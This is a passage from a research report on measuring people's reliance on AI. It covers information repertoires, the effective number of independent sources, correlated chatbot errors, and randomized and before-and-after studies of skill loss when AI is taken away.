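The estimate of *m* describes an average person, so an expert who uses the AI to save time and a beginner who could not do the work without it can get the same score. Telling them apart requires testing them without the AI.

### Answers that cannot be marked right or wrong

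People also ask chatbots for opinions, explanations and advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, so the right-or-wrong scores do not apply to them.

Shodunke and Olayemi (2026), in *Trust and Cognitive Shifts*, tried a version of the test that doesn't need a correct answer. They asked 21 engineering students open questions, such as whether people can really understand infinity. The students wrote an answer, saw one from the AI tool they trusted most, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far any revision moved towards the AI's wording and divided this by the total change in the answer. The resulting ratio resembles the weight of advice but has a different denominator.

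The students revised only two of 45 answers, and one of those moved strongly towards the AI's text. Shodunke and Olayemi take this as a sign that the students largely kept their independence. But rewriting a paragraph is more work than changing a multiple-choice answer, so some students may have been persuaded but not bothered to revise. The measure compares words, so it would also miss a student who adopted the AI's argument but phrased it differently.

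Asking people how much the AI influenced them would not solve the problem, because the students' ratings did not consistently match what they had done. In a separate experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

### Real stakes, long use and questions without a first opinion

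Participants have little at stake in most tests. Schemmer and colleagues paid them 12 cents for each correct answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested people without special expertise and seven used simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis also report evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth much more to them. Low-stakes tests may therefore exaggerate over-reliance, while requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice may hide some of it, and the two effects may not cancel out.

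A one-hour test also can't show how trust grows. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term *calibration debt* for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. They argue that many satisfactory answers raise reliance and that serious failures are too rare to bring it back down, but they have not measured this. Raees and Papangelis found that few studies follow reliance over time. Testing the same people every few months would show whether their relative self-reliance falls as they get used to a system.

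The hardest cases to score are those in which the person has no opinion before consulting the AI. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe to take together may have no idea, so a test that makes her answer first will record a guess. If she guesses correctly and then follows the AI's wrong answer, she will appear to have abandoned her own judgement, even though she was only guessing.

Testers could let people answer "I don't know" and score those questions separately, by comparing how often people accept the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. If a patient accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers, she cannot tell them apart, and whether she avoids acting on a wrong one depends on whether she looks for other evidence first.

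## Measuring how many independent channels people use

A patient who accepts whatever a chatbot tells her about her medicines is safer if she also talks to a pharmacist and reads the leaflet, because either may reveal the chatbot's mistakes. It is fairly easy to count the channels she uses but harder to know whether they are independent, since a chatbot, a search summary and a news app may all repeat the same article or run on the same model.

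### Describing a person's information repertoire

An *information repertoire* is the set of channels a person uses for information, along with each channel's share of that use. The idea comes from research on media audiences. In 2012 Hasebrink and Domeyer proposed treating everything a person reads, watches and listens to as one pattern, and asking what each part means to that person. In *Beyond the Here and Now of News Audiences*, Peters and Schroder quote a definition of a repertoire as "the entirety of different media that a person regularly uses". They add that it is fairly stable and changes gradually. A survey of people who started using a chatbot last month may therefore measure their habits before they have settled.

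Hasebrink and Hepp (2016), in *How to research cross-media practices?*, distinguish an individual's media repertoire from the *media ensemble* of a group, such as a family or an organisation. A council clerk who asks his chatbot everything has a narrow repertoire. If the council still subscribed to a legal bulletin that a colleague read, it would have a way to catch mistakes he missed.

Surveys are the cheapest way to measure repertoires. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, asks adults which news sources they use and calculates each outlet's share of all mentions. Ofcom's *News consumption in the UK* (2013) presents this *share of references* as its measure of news use across platforms, since it puts newspapers, television channels and websites on one scale. When Ofcom reviewed an acquisition by DMGT, the publisher of the *Daily Mail*, it estimated that DMGT's share would rise only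 from 3.57% to 3.63%. These figures describe the whole market, so measuring independence would require calculating shares for each person.

Survey answers depend on what people remember and how they understand the question. The Media Leader's *Dear Ofcom*, an opinion piece in a trade publication, blamed Ofcom's method for a finding that only 34% of people over 16 read news brands in print and online. Publishers would prefer a higher figure, but someone who reads a newspaper's article on Facebook may well not think of it as reading a newspaper. Some respondents may also understate their use of AI because they think it looks bad, as Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) note in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*.

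Diaries, in which people write down each thing they look up, rely less on memory, but keeping one is tedious and may change people's habits. In *Contextualized Repertoire Maps*, Merten mapped people's media use and combined the maps with interviews and observation. Such work can show why a person trusts one channel over another, though it is too slow for a national indicator. Browsing panels record the pages that volunteers open, but miss television, conversations and, often, phone use.

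Researchers also have to decide whether to measure each channel's share by time, number of uses, or something else. Someone who watches an hour of television news and asks a chatbot three one-minute questions spends 5% of her time with the chatbot, but it accounts for 75% of her uses. A good compromise for measuring independence is to ask where she went for each of the last ten things she wanted to find out, which records when she relied on a channel for an answer.

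### Who gets news from chatbots

Most surveys of chatbots as an information channel ask about news. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 *Digital News Report*. It found that 10% had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Weekly use grew mainly in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that it stayed at 4% in the UK and 6% in the US.

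Chatbot use was highest among the most intensive news users, at 18%, compared with 7% among people who got news once a day. This is reassuring about today's chatbot users, who have plenty of other channels. But according to Tobitt, the share of "news lovers" has fallen from 29% to 22% since 2021, while the share of casual users has risen from 16% to 25%. If chatbots spread to casual users, the new chatbot users will start with fewer other channels.

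Estimates of how many people use AI as a source depend heavily on how the question is worded. In August 2025, Pew Research Center found that 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and fewer than 1% preferred chatbots to other sources. RIA Novosti's *Опрос* (2026), a Russian state news agency's summary, puts Pew's figure for November 2026 at about one in seven. Surveys that ask about information in general find much higher use. Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026) reports that 38% of people in a later Reuters Institute survey of nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. An indicator restricted to news would therefore miss most of the questions people ask AI, including those about medicines and planning deadlines.

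### Whether chatbots add to other channels or replace them

The 1% figure suggests that chatbots mostly add to what people already use, and interviews suggest the same. In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 53 people in India and the US. Most used chatbots as a supplement, moving back and forth between them and news sites, search engines and official sources (CNTI, 2026). But CNTI recruited only people who followed current events at least somewhat closely, so the interviews can't show whether this is also true of people who follow them less.

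Browsing records are less reassuring. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used a panel of US desktop computers to compare 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly with households that began later. Before they began, the 1,008 households made about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. In their first four weeks with ChatGPT, they made about nine more a week than the comparison suggested. By weeks 20 to 30, they made about 14 fewer, a drop of 39%.

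The households chose when to start, so ChatGPT may not have caused the drop. For example, someone might start using ChatGPT and search more when they begin a job hunt, then search less once it ends. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change whose timing OpenAI chose, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account on 5 February 2025. They compared 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had used Google's Gemini. They detected no overall change in conventional searches, though the estimate could be off by nearly four searches a week in either direction.

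Households that had searched relatively little made 3.7 fewer searches a week (36%). This is the group one would worry about, but the result is hard to interpret because their use of ChatGPT rose by only about one session every nine weeks. To account for the drop, each extra session would have had to replace about 34 searches. The new feature may also have changed how they used conversations they would have had anyway, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

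Blank and colleagues tried to separate the effect of using ChatGPT from differences between households that choose to use it and those that don't. To do this, they used browsing in 2021 to predict which households would later find ChatGPT useful. They estimate that using it cut the share of browsing time spent on search sites by about 18 percentage points and on news sites by about 4. They also estimate that total browsing more than tripled, mostly through leisure, so the smaller share for news doesn't necessarily mean less time spent on it.

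AI summaries in search engines may work differently from chatbots because they appear during a search and link to their sources. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found that such summaries increased engagement on the discussion site Reddit, and cites an estimate that adopting chatbots cuts total searches by about 20%.

The evidence suggests that chatbots add a channel for keen news readers while gradually replacing some use of search engines. This shift could reduce people's contact with other sources, because search engines send people to them more often. In the records that Shi and colleagues studied, 31.1% of Google queries led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. Many of the ChatGPT sessions involved tasks that need no source, such as drafting, so the gap partly reflects different uses.

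### The effective number of sources

A plain count treats a channel somebody uses every day and one she opens twice a year as equals. The *effective number of sources* corrects for this. It is the number of equally used sources that would give the same concentration as the observed shares:

effective number of sources = 1 / Σp²

Here *p* is each channel's share of a person's look-ups, and Σp² is the sum of the squared shares. This sum is the chance that two of the person's look-ups, picked at random, used the same channel. Competition authorities use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge how concentrated a market is.

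Suppose a person gets 40% of her information from a chatbot, 30% from a newspaper, 20% from television and 10% from friends. The squares of these shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so her effective number of channels is 1/0.30, or 3.3. If the chatbot's share rises to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, the squares add up to 0.52 and the effective number falls to 1.9, although she still uses four channels.

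Shi and colleagues use a version of the index that subtracts the lowest value possible for a given number of websites. This suits their comparison of how evenly ChatGPT and Google spread visitors. But a person who uses two sources equally and a person who uses ten equally would both score zero, so it would be a poor measure of independence on its own.

Their results do show why the calculation has to start with individuals. Pooled over all households, visits from Google were about 3.5 times as concentrated as visits from ChatGPT. Within one household in one week, ChatGPT's visits were no more spread out than Google's, and among households that made at least ten visits from each, ChatGPT's were more concentrated (0.130 against 0.077 on the index). Different households seem to have favoured different sites. In the same way, four people who each read only one newspaper, all different, have an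 effective number of 4 as a group but 1 each. An average for the population would therefore be more useful if reported with the share of people below some low value, such as 1.5.

Short diaries make people look more dependent than they are. Someone who uses four channels equally will rarely spread ten look-ups evenly among them, so her diary will on average give an effective number of about 3.1 instead of 4. Researchers can correct this by dividing the number of pairs of entries that used the same channel by the total number of possible pairs, which gives an unbiased estimate of Σp².

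### When several channels share one source

Suppose a woman gets 30% of her information from a chatbot, 20% from search summaries, 20% from a news app that puts AI-written bullet points above its articles, 20% from a printed newspaper and 10% from her sister. Her effective number of channels is 4.5. If one company's model writes the chatbot's answers, the search summaries and the bullet points, and she doesn't read the pages and articles they summarize, it would be fairer to count them as one channel. Her shares are then 70%, 20% and 10%, and her effective number is 1.9.

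Channels that seem separate can carry the same material. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20% of people in nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews and its chatbot Gemini took significantly more material from Google-owned websites than its ordinary search did. Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* (2026) mentions that Apple has deals with more than 20 news organisations, including the BBC and CNN, to supply news to its AI assistant Siri. Someone who watches the BBC and asks Siri may hear the same report twice.

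Overlap can also make a repertoire look narrower than it is. Ofcom lists Meta (39%) and Google (34%) among the UK's most widely used news providers, behind the BBC (67%), but much of what people read on Facebook comes from news organisations. A person who reads five newspapers through Facebook gets news from five origins by one route. Researchers should record both, because a shared route can fail or filter every origin at once.

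People may also let a chatbot choose their other channels. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of people who used chatbots for news had asked one to assess a news source. Some participants in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* asked a chatbot to recommend good sources and then went to those directly. If the chatbot steers people away from a good newspaper, they won't find that out by reading the sources it recommends.

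Adding shares together assumes that the overlapping channels always make the same mistakes. More often they make some of the same mistakes. Their correlation, written ρ (rho), measures this. It is 0 when one source's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 when they always err together. If people average *n* estimates that are equally reliable and equally correlated, the remaining error is as large as if they had averaged this many independent ones:

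n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent sources. More sources with the same correlation add little, because even a thousand would count as just under two.

This formula assumes that all sources are used equally, and the effective number assumes that they are independent. The two measures combine as 1 / (Σp² + ρ(1 − Σp²)). The table applies this expression to three repertoires of four channels.

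| Shares | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10% | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

A person gains a lot by spreading her look-ups more evenly across channels if the channels are independent, but little if their correlation is 0.5. In the second case, she would do better to replace one of the channels with an unrelated one, such as a phone call to the planning office.

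Researchers can estimate ρ by asking each channel the same questions, with known answers. If two channels are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of questions. If both are wrong on 5.5%, the correlation is (0.055 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.5. Researchers have to estimate ρ separately for each subject, because a newspaper and a chatbot might share errors about foreign wars but not about local bus times.

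### Different chatbots, the same mistakes

Using chatbots from different companies gives people less independence than they might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% for random choice, and 42% of the time on another set, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when the accurate models came from different companies and had different designs.

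These percentages show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ, which also depends on how often the models are wrong together. Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the similarity, because independent guessers would also favor the more tempting wrong options. Still, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did.

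Newer evidence suggests that better models have not solved the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5% of the questions, while a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%. Weaker models in the pool could have lowered the vote's accuracy. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote did not reliably select the correct answer.

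Shared mistakes weaken the commonest check among the people CNTI interviewed, which was to compare two chatbots.

### What shared mistakes do to group judgments

Groups often judge better than their members because one person's mistakes cancel out another's. A shared chatbot weakens this effect even when it is more accurate than any member. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Alone, each would be right 70% of the time, independently of the others, but some copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

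| People who copy the chatbot | Majority right when the chatbot is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 93% | 99% |
| 30 | 42% | 94% |
| 40 | 1% | 90% |
| 101 | 0% | 90% |

Each person who starts copying the chatbot becomes more accurate, going from 70% to 90%, but the group becomes less accurate. With 20 copiers, the other 81 people can usually outvote the chatbot's mistakes. With 40 copiers, the other 61 almost never can, even though they are still the majority.

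Real groups start from a worse position than the top row, because people also pick up mistakes from the same newspapers and rumours. If their judgments were already highly correlated, a good chatbot could improve the group's judgment. The loss would be smaller if the copiers used several chatbots with unrelated errors, though the studies of shared errors suggest that current models' errors are far from unrelated. The example covers only questions that people can answer reasonably well alone. On a question where most of them would be guessing, such as a drug interaction, the group would do better to follow the chatbot.

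### Many channels and one view

A high effective number can be misleading even when no AI is involved. Someone who follows six websites that all copy the same false story has as high a number as someone who reads six careful newspapers. AI can make the copying harder to notice. Many of the Indian interviewees in CNTI's study used chatbots to escape the bias of the mainstream media, although the models were trained largely on those media. Only one interviewee, an American, wondered how much of an answer came from each source. He suspected an answer might be 70% Fox News and wanted an even split with CNN.

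A low number can also be harmless. A patient who asks the same excellent pharmacist about everything has an effective number of 1 and good reason to trust him. The number measures use, whereas epistemic independence is an ability. Suppose Marta, the careful clerk, gets 60% of her answers from the chatbot, 25% from the regulations, 10% from the planning officer and 5% from her association. Her effective number is 2.3. If the chatbot's share rose to 90%, the number would fall to about 1.2, even though she could still phone the planning officer.

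Surveys should therefore also ask where people would go if their main channel were unavailable or they doubted its answer. Colin would probably say he would look in the regulations, although he doesn't know which ones apply. A tester can check whether a back-up works by asking people to answer one real question with it.

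## Testing how people perform when AI is unavailable

An *unaided test* measures how well someone performs without AI. It can be as small as asking her to answer one question without her chatbot. Researchers have given longer tests to schoolchildren, programmers, doctors and people judging news. A low score doesn't by itself show that AI did harm, because the person may have been just as bad at the task before she started using it. To measure harm, the tester has to estimate how she would have done if she had never used AI.

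### How much of a fall to blame on AI

Suppose a group of people scores 70 out of 100 on a test of judging health claims. They then use a chatbot for six months, take a similar test without it, and score 60. A comparison group of similar people who don't use AI scores 70 at the start and 68 six months later.

The AI users' scores fell by 10 points, and the comparison group's fell by 2 without AI. The comparison group's drop may have occurred because the later test was slightly harder or because people tried less hard the second time. The AI users would probably have lost those 2 points anyway, so the loss from AI use is 8 points.

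The *retention ratio* is people's unaided performance after a period of AI use, divided by that of comparable people who did not use AI. Here it is 60/68, or 0.88. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a ratio above 1 means that AI users do better unaided than the comparison group.

This simple division works because both groups started at 70. If the AI users had started at 75, the tester would first need to divide each group's later score by its own starting score. The ratio would then be (60/75) / (68/70), or 0.82.

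The ratio also depends on which score represents no ability. If the claims were either true or false, people could get 50 by guessing. The AI users would be 10 points above guessing and the comparison group 18, so the AI users would have kept only 56% of the ability that the test measures. Researchers should therefore report the scores as well as the ratio.

### Three losses that look the same on the day

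A group of AI users who score 60 when similar people score 68 may have one of three problems. Their skill may have *decayed* from lack of practice. They may *never have learned* it, because the AI did the work while they were beginners. Or they may be experiencing a *switching cost*, a short dip while they get used to working alone again.

Medical writers usually use "deskilling" to mean only decay. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, for example, defines it as the degradation of competencies that clinicians had already acquired. It matters whether decay or something else is the cause, because people with decayed skills need practice, beginners need teaching, and people who are slow to switch to working without AI may just need some warning.

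A tester can tell the three apart with a baseline from before people had the AI, a comparison group that never used it, and a retest some days later. The scores in the table are invented.

| Group | Before AI | Day the AI goes away | Some days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced people who never used AI | 70 | 68 | 68 |
| AI users whose skill decayed | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| AI users with a switching cost | 70 | 60 | 68 |
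| Beginners who never used AI | 50 | 68 | 68 |
| Beginners who used AI and never learned | 50 | 60 | 60 |

All three groups of AI users score 60 on the day of the test. The baseline shows that the beginners improved, though by less than they would have without AI. The retest shows which experienced users recover once they have adjusted to working without it.

People who spend several days without AI also get some practice, so if their performance recovers, they may be relearning a decayed skill. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. It adds that quick relearning helps little in fields such as aviation and medicine, where someone may need the skill immediately. Retesting after two or three days instead of a month leaves less time for relearning to affect the result.

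Some evidence suggests that switching from working with AI to working without it can add mental load, apart from any loss of skill. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 software developers studied code with and without AI while responding to small touch signals. Slower responses indicate a heavier mental load. The developers responded 11.2% more slowly with AI, and the extra load continued when they took a test without it, although they didn't rate the work as harder. The experiment was too short for skill loss to be a likely explanation. Almost everyone did well on the test, so the experiment can't show whether the extra load would cause mistakes on harder questions.

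### Giving people AI at random, then taking it away

The strongest design randomly assigns access to AI and then tests everyone without it. Random assignment should make the groups alike in ability and motivation, so a difference in their performance is good evidence that access to AI caused it. These trials have been short, though, and two of the best known tested people who were learning something new. They show that AI can keep people from learning but provide little evidence about whether it weakens skills people already have.

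*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. According to Wharton's own publication, Knowledge at Wharton, some pupils practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a tutoring version that gave hints, and the rest with only their usual materials.

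KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test without AI. Their retention ratio was therefore about 0.83. Pupils with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test than pupils without AI. The tutoring version's hints prevented the harm, but performance with the AI was still a poor guide to what pupils had learned.

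*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a smaller trial with 52 programmers. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, but the AI assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of Python programming tools that none of them had used before. Half could ask the AI for help, and it could write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

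The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary, and the AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The Turkish pupils scored 17% below their comparison group. The programmers scored 17 percentage points below theirs, which is a larger relative drop of a quarter and gives a retention ratio of 0.75.

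Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the AI. Seven programmers asked it only about concepts and averaged 65% on the quiz, almost as high as the group without AI. Four had it write all their code and averaged 39%. These groups were very small, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions and learned more.

A third set of trials shows how much the ratio can change when researchers fix a flaw. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked 354 people to solve fraction problems. For the first 12 problems, some had an AI assistant that gave the right answer on request. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and the others 74%, a ratio of 0.77.

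However, Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who were bad at fractions would fail this check without AI but could pass with it by asking for the answers. The comparison group therefore lost 43 of its 163 members, probably including most of its weakest, while the AI group lost 6 of 191.

In a second trial, with 585 people after exclusions, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before introducing the AI and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the comparison group a panel of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did, so that both groups lost something. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%, a ratio of 0.92. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 0.85 and 0.99. A tester with 50 people in each group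 would be much less able to tell whether a small loss was real.

Skill decay can hardly explain this result, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The AI users had missed about ten minutes of practice and also had to switch to working alone, and a single test immediately afterwards can't separate the effects of the two. Liu and colleagues also think that people who get instant answers become less willing to persist. Another trial, on reading comprehension, had a similar result.

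Kuhn and colleagues cite these trials for the contrast between people who used AI for solutions and people who used it for hints. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. But the 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% for the comparison group, which had the same amount of help. They were probably more skilled or more motivated to begin with, although the easy pretest had not shown it. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

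AI can also teach skills. Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, compared three groups of 90 pupils who studied how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the question with an AI that asked questions and pressed for evidence but would not make the decision. Another did the same investigation with printed questions, and the third had ordinary lessons. All three groups improved on a worksheet completed before and after, and the AI group improved most. Within that group, pupils who more often checked the AI's claims against the sources improved more.

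This is weaker evidence than the Turkish trial. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each kind of lesson, so a good teacher or a lively class could explain some of the difference, and the pupils who checked most may have been the most diligent. But like the Turkish and programming trials, the result suggests that people lose less when the AI leaves them some of the work.

### Comparing people before and after

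When researchers can't assign AI use at random, they can test the same people without AI before and after they start using it. This design suits studies of skill decay in experienced people, who already have the skill at the first test. Without a comparison group, though, it can't show what caused a drop in performance.

The best-known example is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues cite. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using software that points out possible growths in the bowel during some of their examinations. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations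 after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about 21%.

The review points out that the season, the mix of patients or some other factor could have changed over those months. For instance, if doctors used the software on the patients they were most worried about, there would have been fewer adenomas to find in the examinations without it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

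| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the doctors lost it, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer growths at the end than at the start, five found more and two stayed about the same.

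Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the Polish decline may have been a temporary effect that disappears after people stop using AI. They also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors for three years after the software arrived and found no decline in examinations without it. This fits poorly with their explanation, because those doctors were also still using the software, though three years of extra experience could have hidden a decline.

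The Norwegian result has the same weakness. The less experienced doctors did their last-phase examinations an average of about 17 months after their first-phase ones, so they had time to improve. Because the study had no group that never used the software, learning could have masked a loss of skill. Some of these doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, and people may not come to rely on a tool that doesn't help them. Even for that group, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

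### Judging news after a month with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the study closest to everyday use of an AI intermediary. Participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated. In each of three sessions over four weeks, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who began, 67 finished and passed the attention checks.

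The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people used it. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Nearly all of the fall was on fake items, and people recognised real news about as well as before.

Scores from the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, showed a smaller fall of 6.8 points over the four weeks. This change was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Since people seemed to recover at least partly between sessions, Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence accounts for some of the larger fall. That looks more like temporary difficulty in switching to work without AI than a loss of skill, but the data don't rule out some loss.

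The researchers had no group without AI, as they acknowledge, so they can't calculate a retention ratio. People who judged pictures for a month without a chatbot might have become bored and careless too. With only 49 items spread over the sessions, the items in later sessions may also have been harder.

The 15-point fall in unaided performance is relative to the end of the first session, when participants had already used the chatbot once. Conner-Simons made the result sound stronger in MIT's news article, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, by writing that performance had fallen compared with before the study started.

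Participants' own assessments would not have been enough to establish whether the chatbot was teaching them to spot false news. Over the month, about 27% became more confident that it was, although there was no sign of improvement in the group's unaided scores.

Rani and colleagues also looked for kinds of conversation that helped people later. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do somewhat worse during the conversation and better on fake items afterwards. But guiding questions correlated even more strongly with people's accuracy before the conversation. The chatbot may have asked more guiding questions of people who were already good at the task, so a randomised trial would have to test whether the questions themselves help.

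### When AI disappears for everyone

People sometimes lose access to AI for reasons unrelated to research. Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT to study 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers became slightly slower at routine tasks.

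A ban has some advantages over an experiment. People are doing their real work, they don't know that anyone is measuring it, and they didn't choose to stop using AI. Researchers can also compare them with people in other countries over the same weeks.

But the ban mainly shows how useful ChatGPT was. An experienced programmer who slows down without it may only be returning to the speed she had before she started using it. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to compare her work during the ban with her work before she ever used ChatGPT, allowing for what she had learned since. ChatGPT had been available only since late 2022, which left little time for skills to fade. Some programmers may also have bypassed the ban or switched to another AI.

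An outage gives even less time, often only a few hours. When the chatbot in the example of the two clerks went down, Colin put his letters aside and waited. A count of letters would show a sharp drop, but most of it could be sensible postponement, since it makes little sense to spend a day on work that will take ten minutes tomorrow. An office could learn more from an outage if it decided beforehand which tasks can't wait, then recorded how many of those tasks people finished and how many mistakes they made.

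Natural experiments are usually worse than before-and-after studies for measuring lost skills because they seldom have a baseline from before people used AI. A natural experiment that had this baseline, and a similar country or office that kept its AI for comparison, would be better than a before-and-after study with no comparison group.

### Which tasks to test

Fractions and Trio code are convenient to test, but people can give up many skills without losing their epistemic independence. Three tasks are worth testing for almost anyone, because people use them to discover that an answer is wrong and find a better one.

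**Finding a source.** Half of the source-tracing task is already done without AI, so that half can serve as the unaided test. If skills decay anywhere, we have some reason to expect it here. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers compared their work with and without AI on 26 points, and the largest difference they reported was searching documentation and forums less with AI. They also reported reading documentation less and talking problems through with colleagues less, but solving hard problems on their own about as often. The comparison relies on their impressions rather than records of their work.

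A test of how well people judge claims without AI needs both true and false claims, scored separately. In the MIT study, an average over all the items would have hidden that people were getting worse only at spotting fakes. Separate scores also show when someone catches every fake by calling everything false.

In one test, people receive a finished AI answer, with no AI to question about it, and have to say what, if anything, is wrong with it. Some of the answers must be right. Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind on roughly this skill, which is also the one people need most when they keep using AI.

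During all three, people should lose only the AI, which answers much of the extended-mind objection to unaided tests.

### Motivation, cheating and unequal tests

A low unaided score may mean that people didn't try. Liu and colleagues paid participants a flat fee, told them that wrong answers had no penalty, and gave them a button to skip a problem. In the first trial, people who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, and the others skipped 11%. Counting skipped problems as wrong, the AI group's score was 0.77 times the others'. Among the problems that people attempted, the AI group got about 71% right and the others about 83%, a ratio of 0.86. The higher ratio probably overstates how well the AI group did, since people tend to skip problems they would have got wrong, so a tester should report both. Paying for correct answers would show how much of the gap comes from a lack of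 effort. Warning a random half of the participants before the AI is removed would show how much comes from surprise.

People may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers had to move to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

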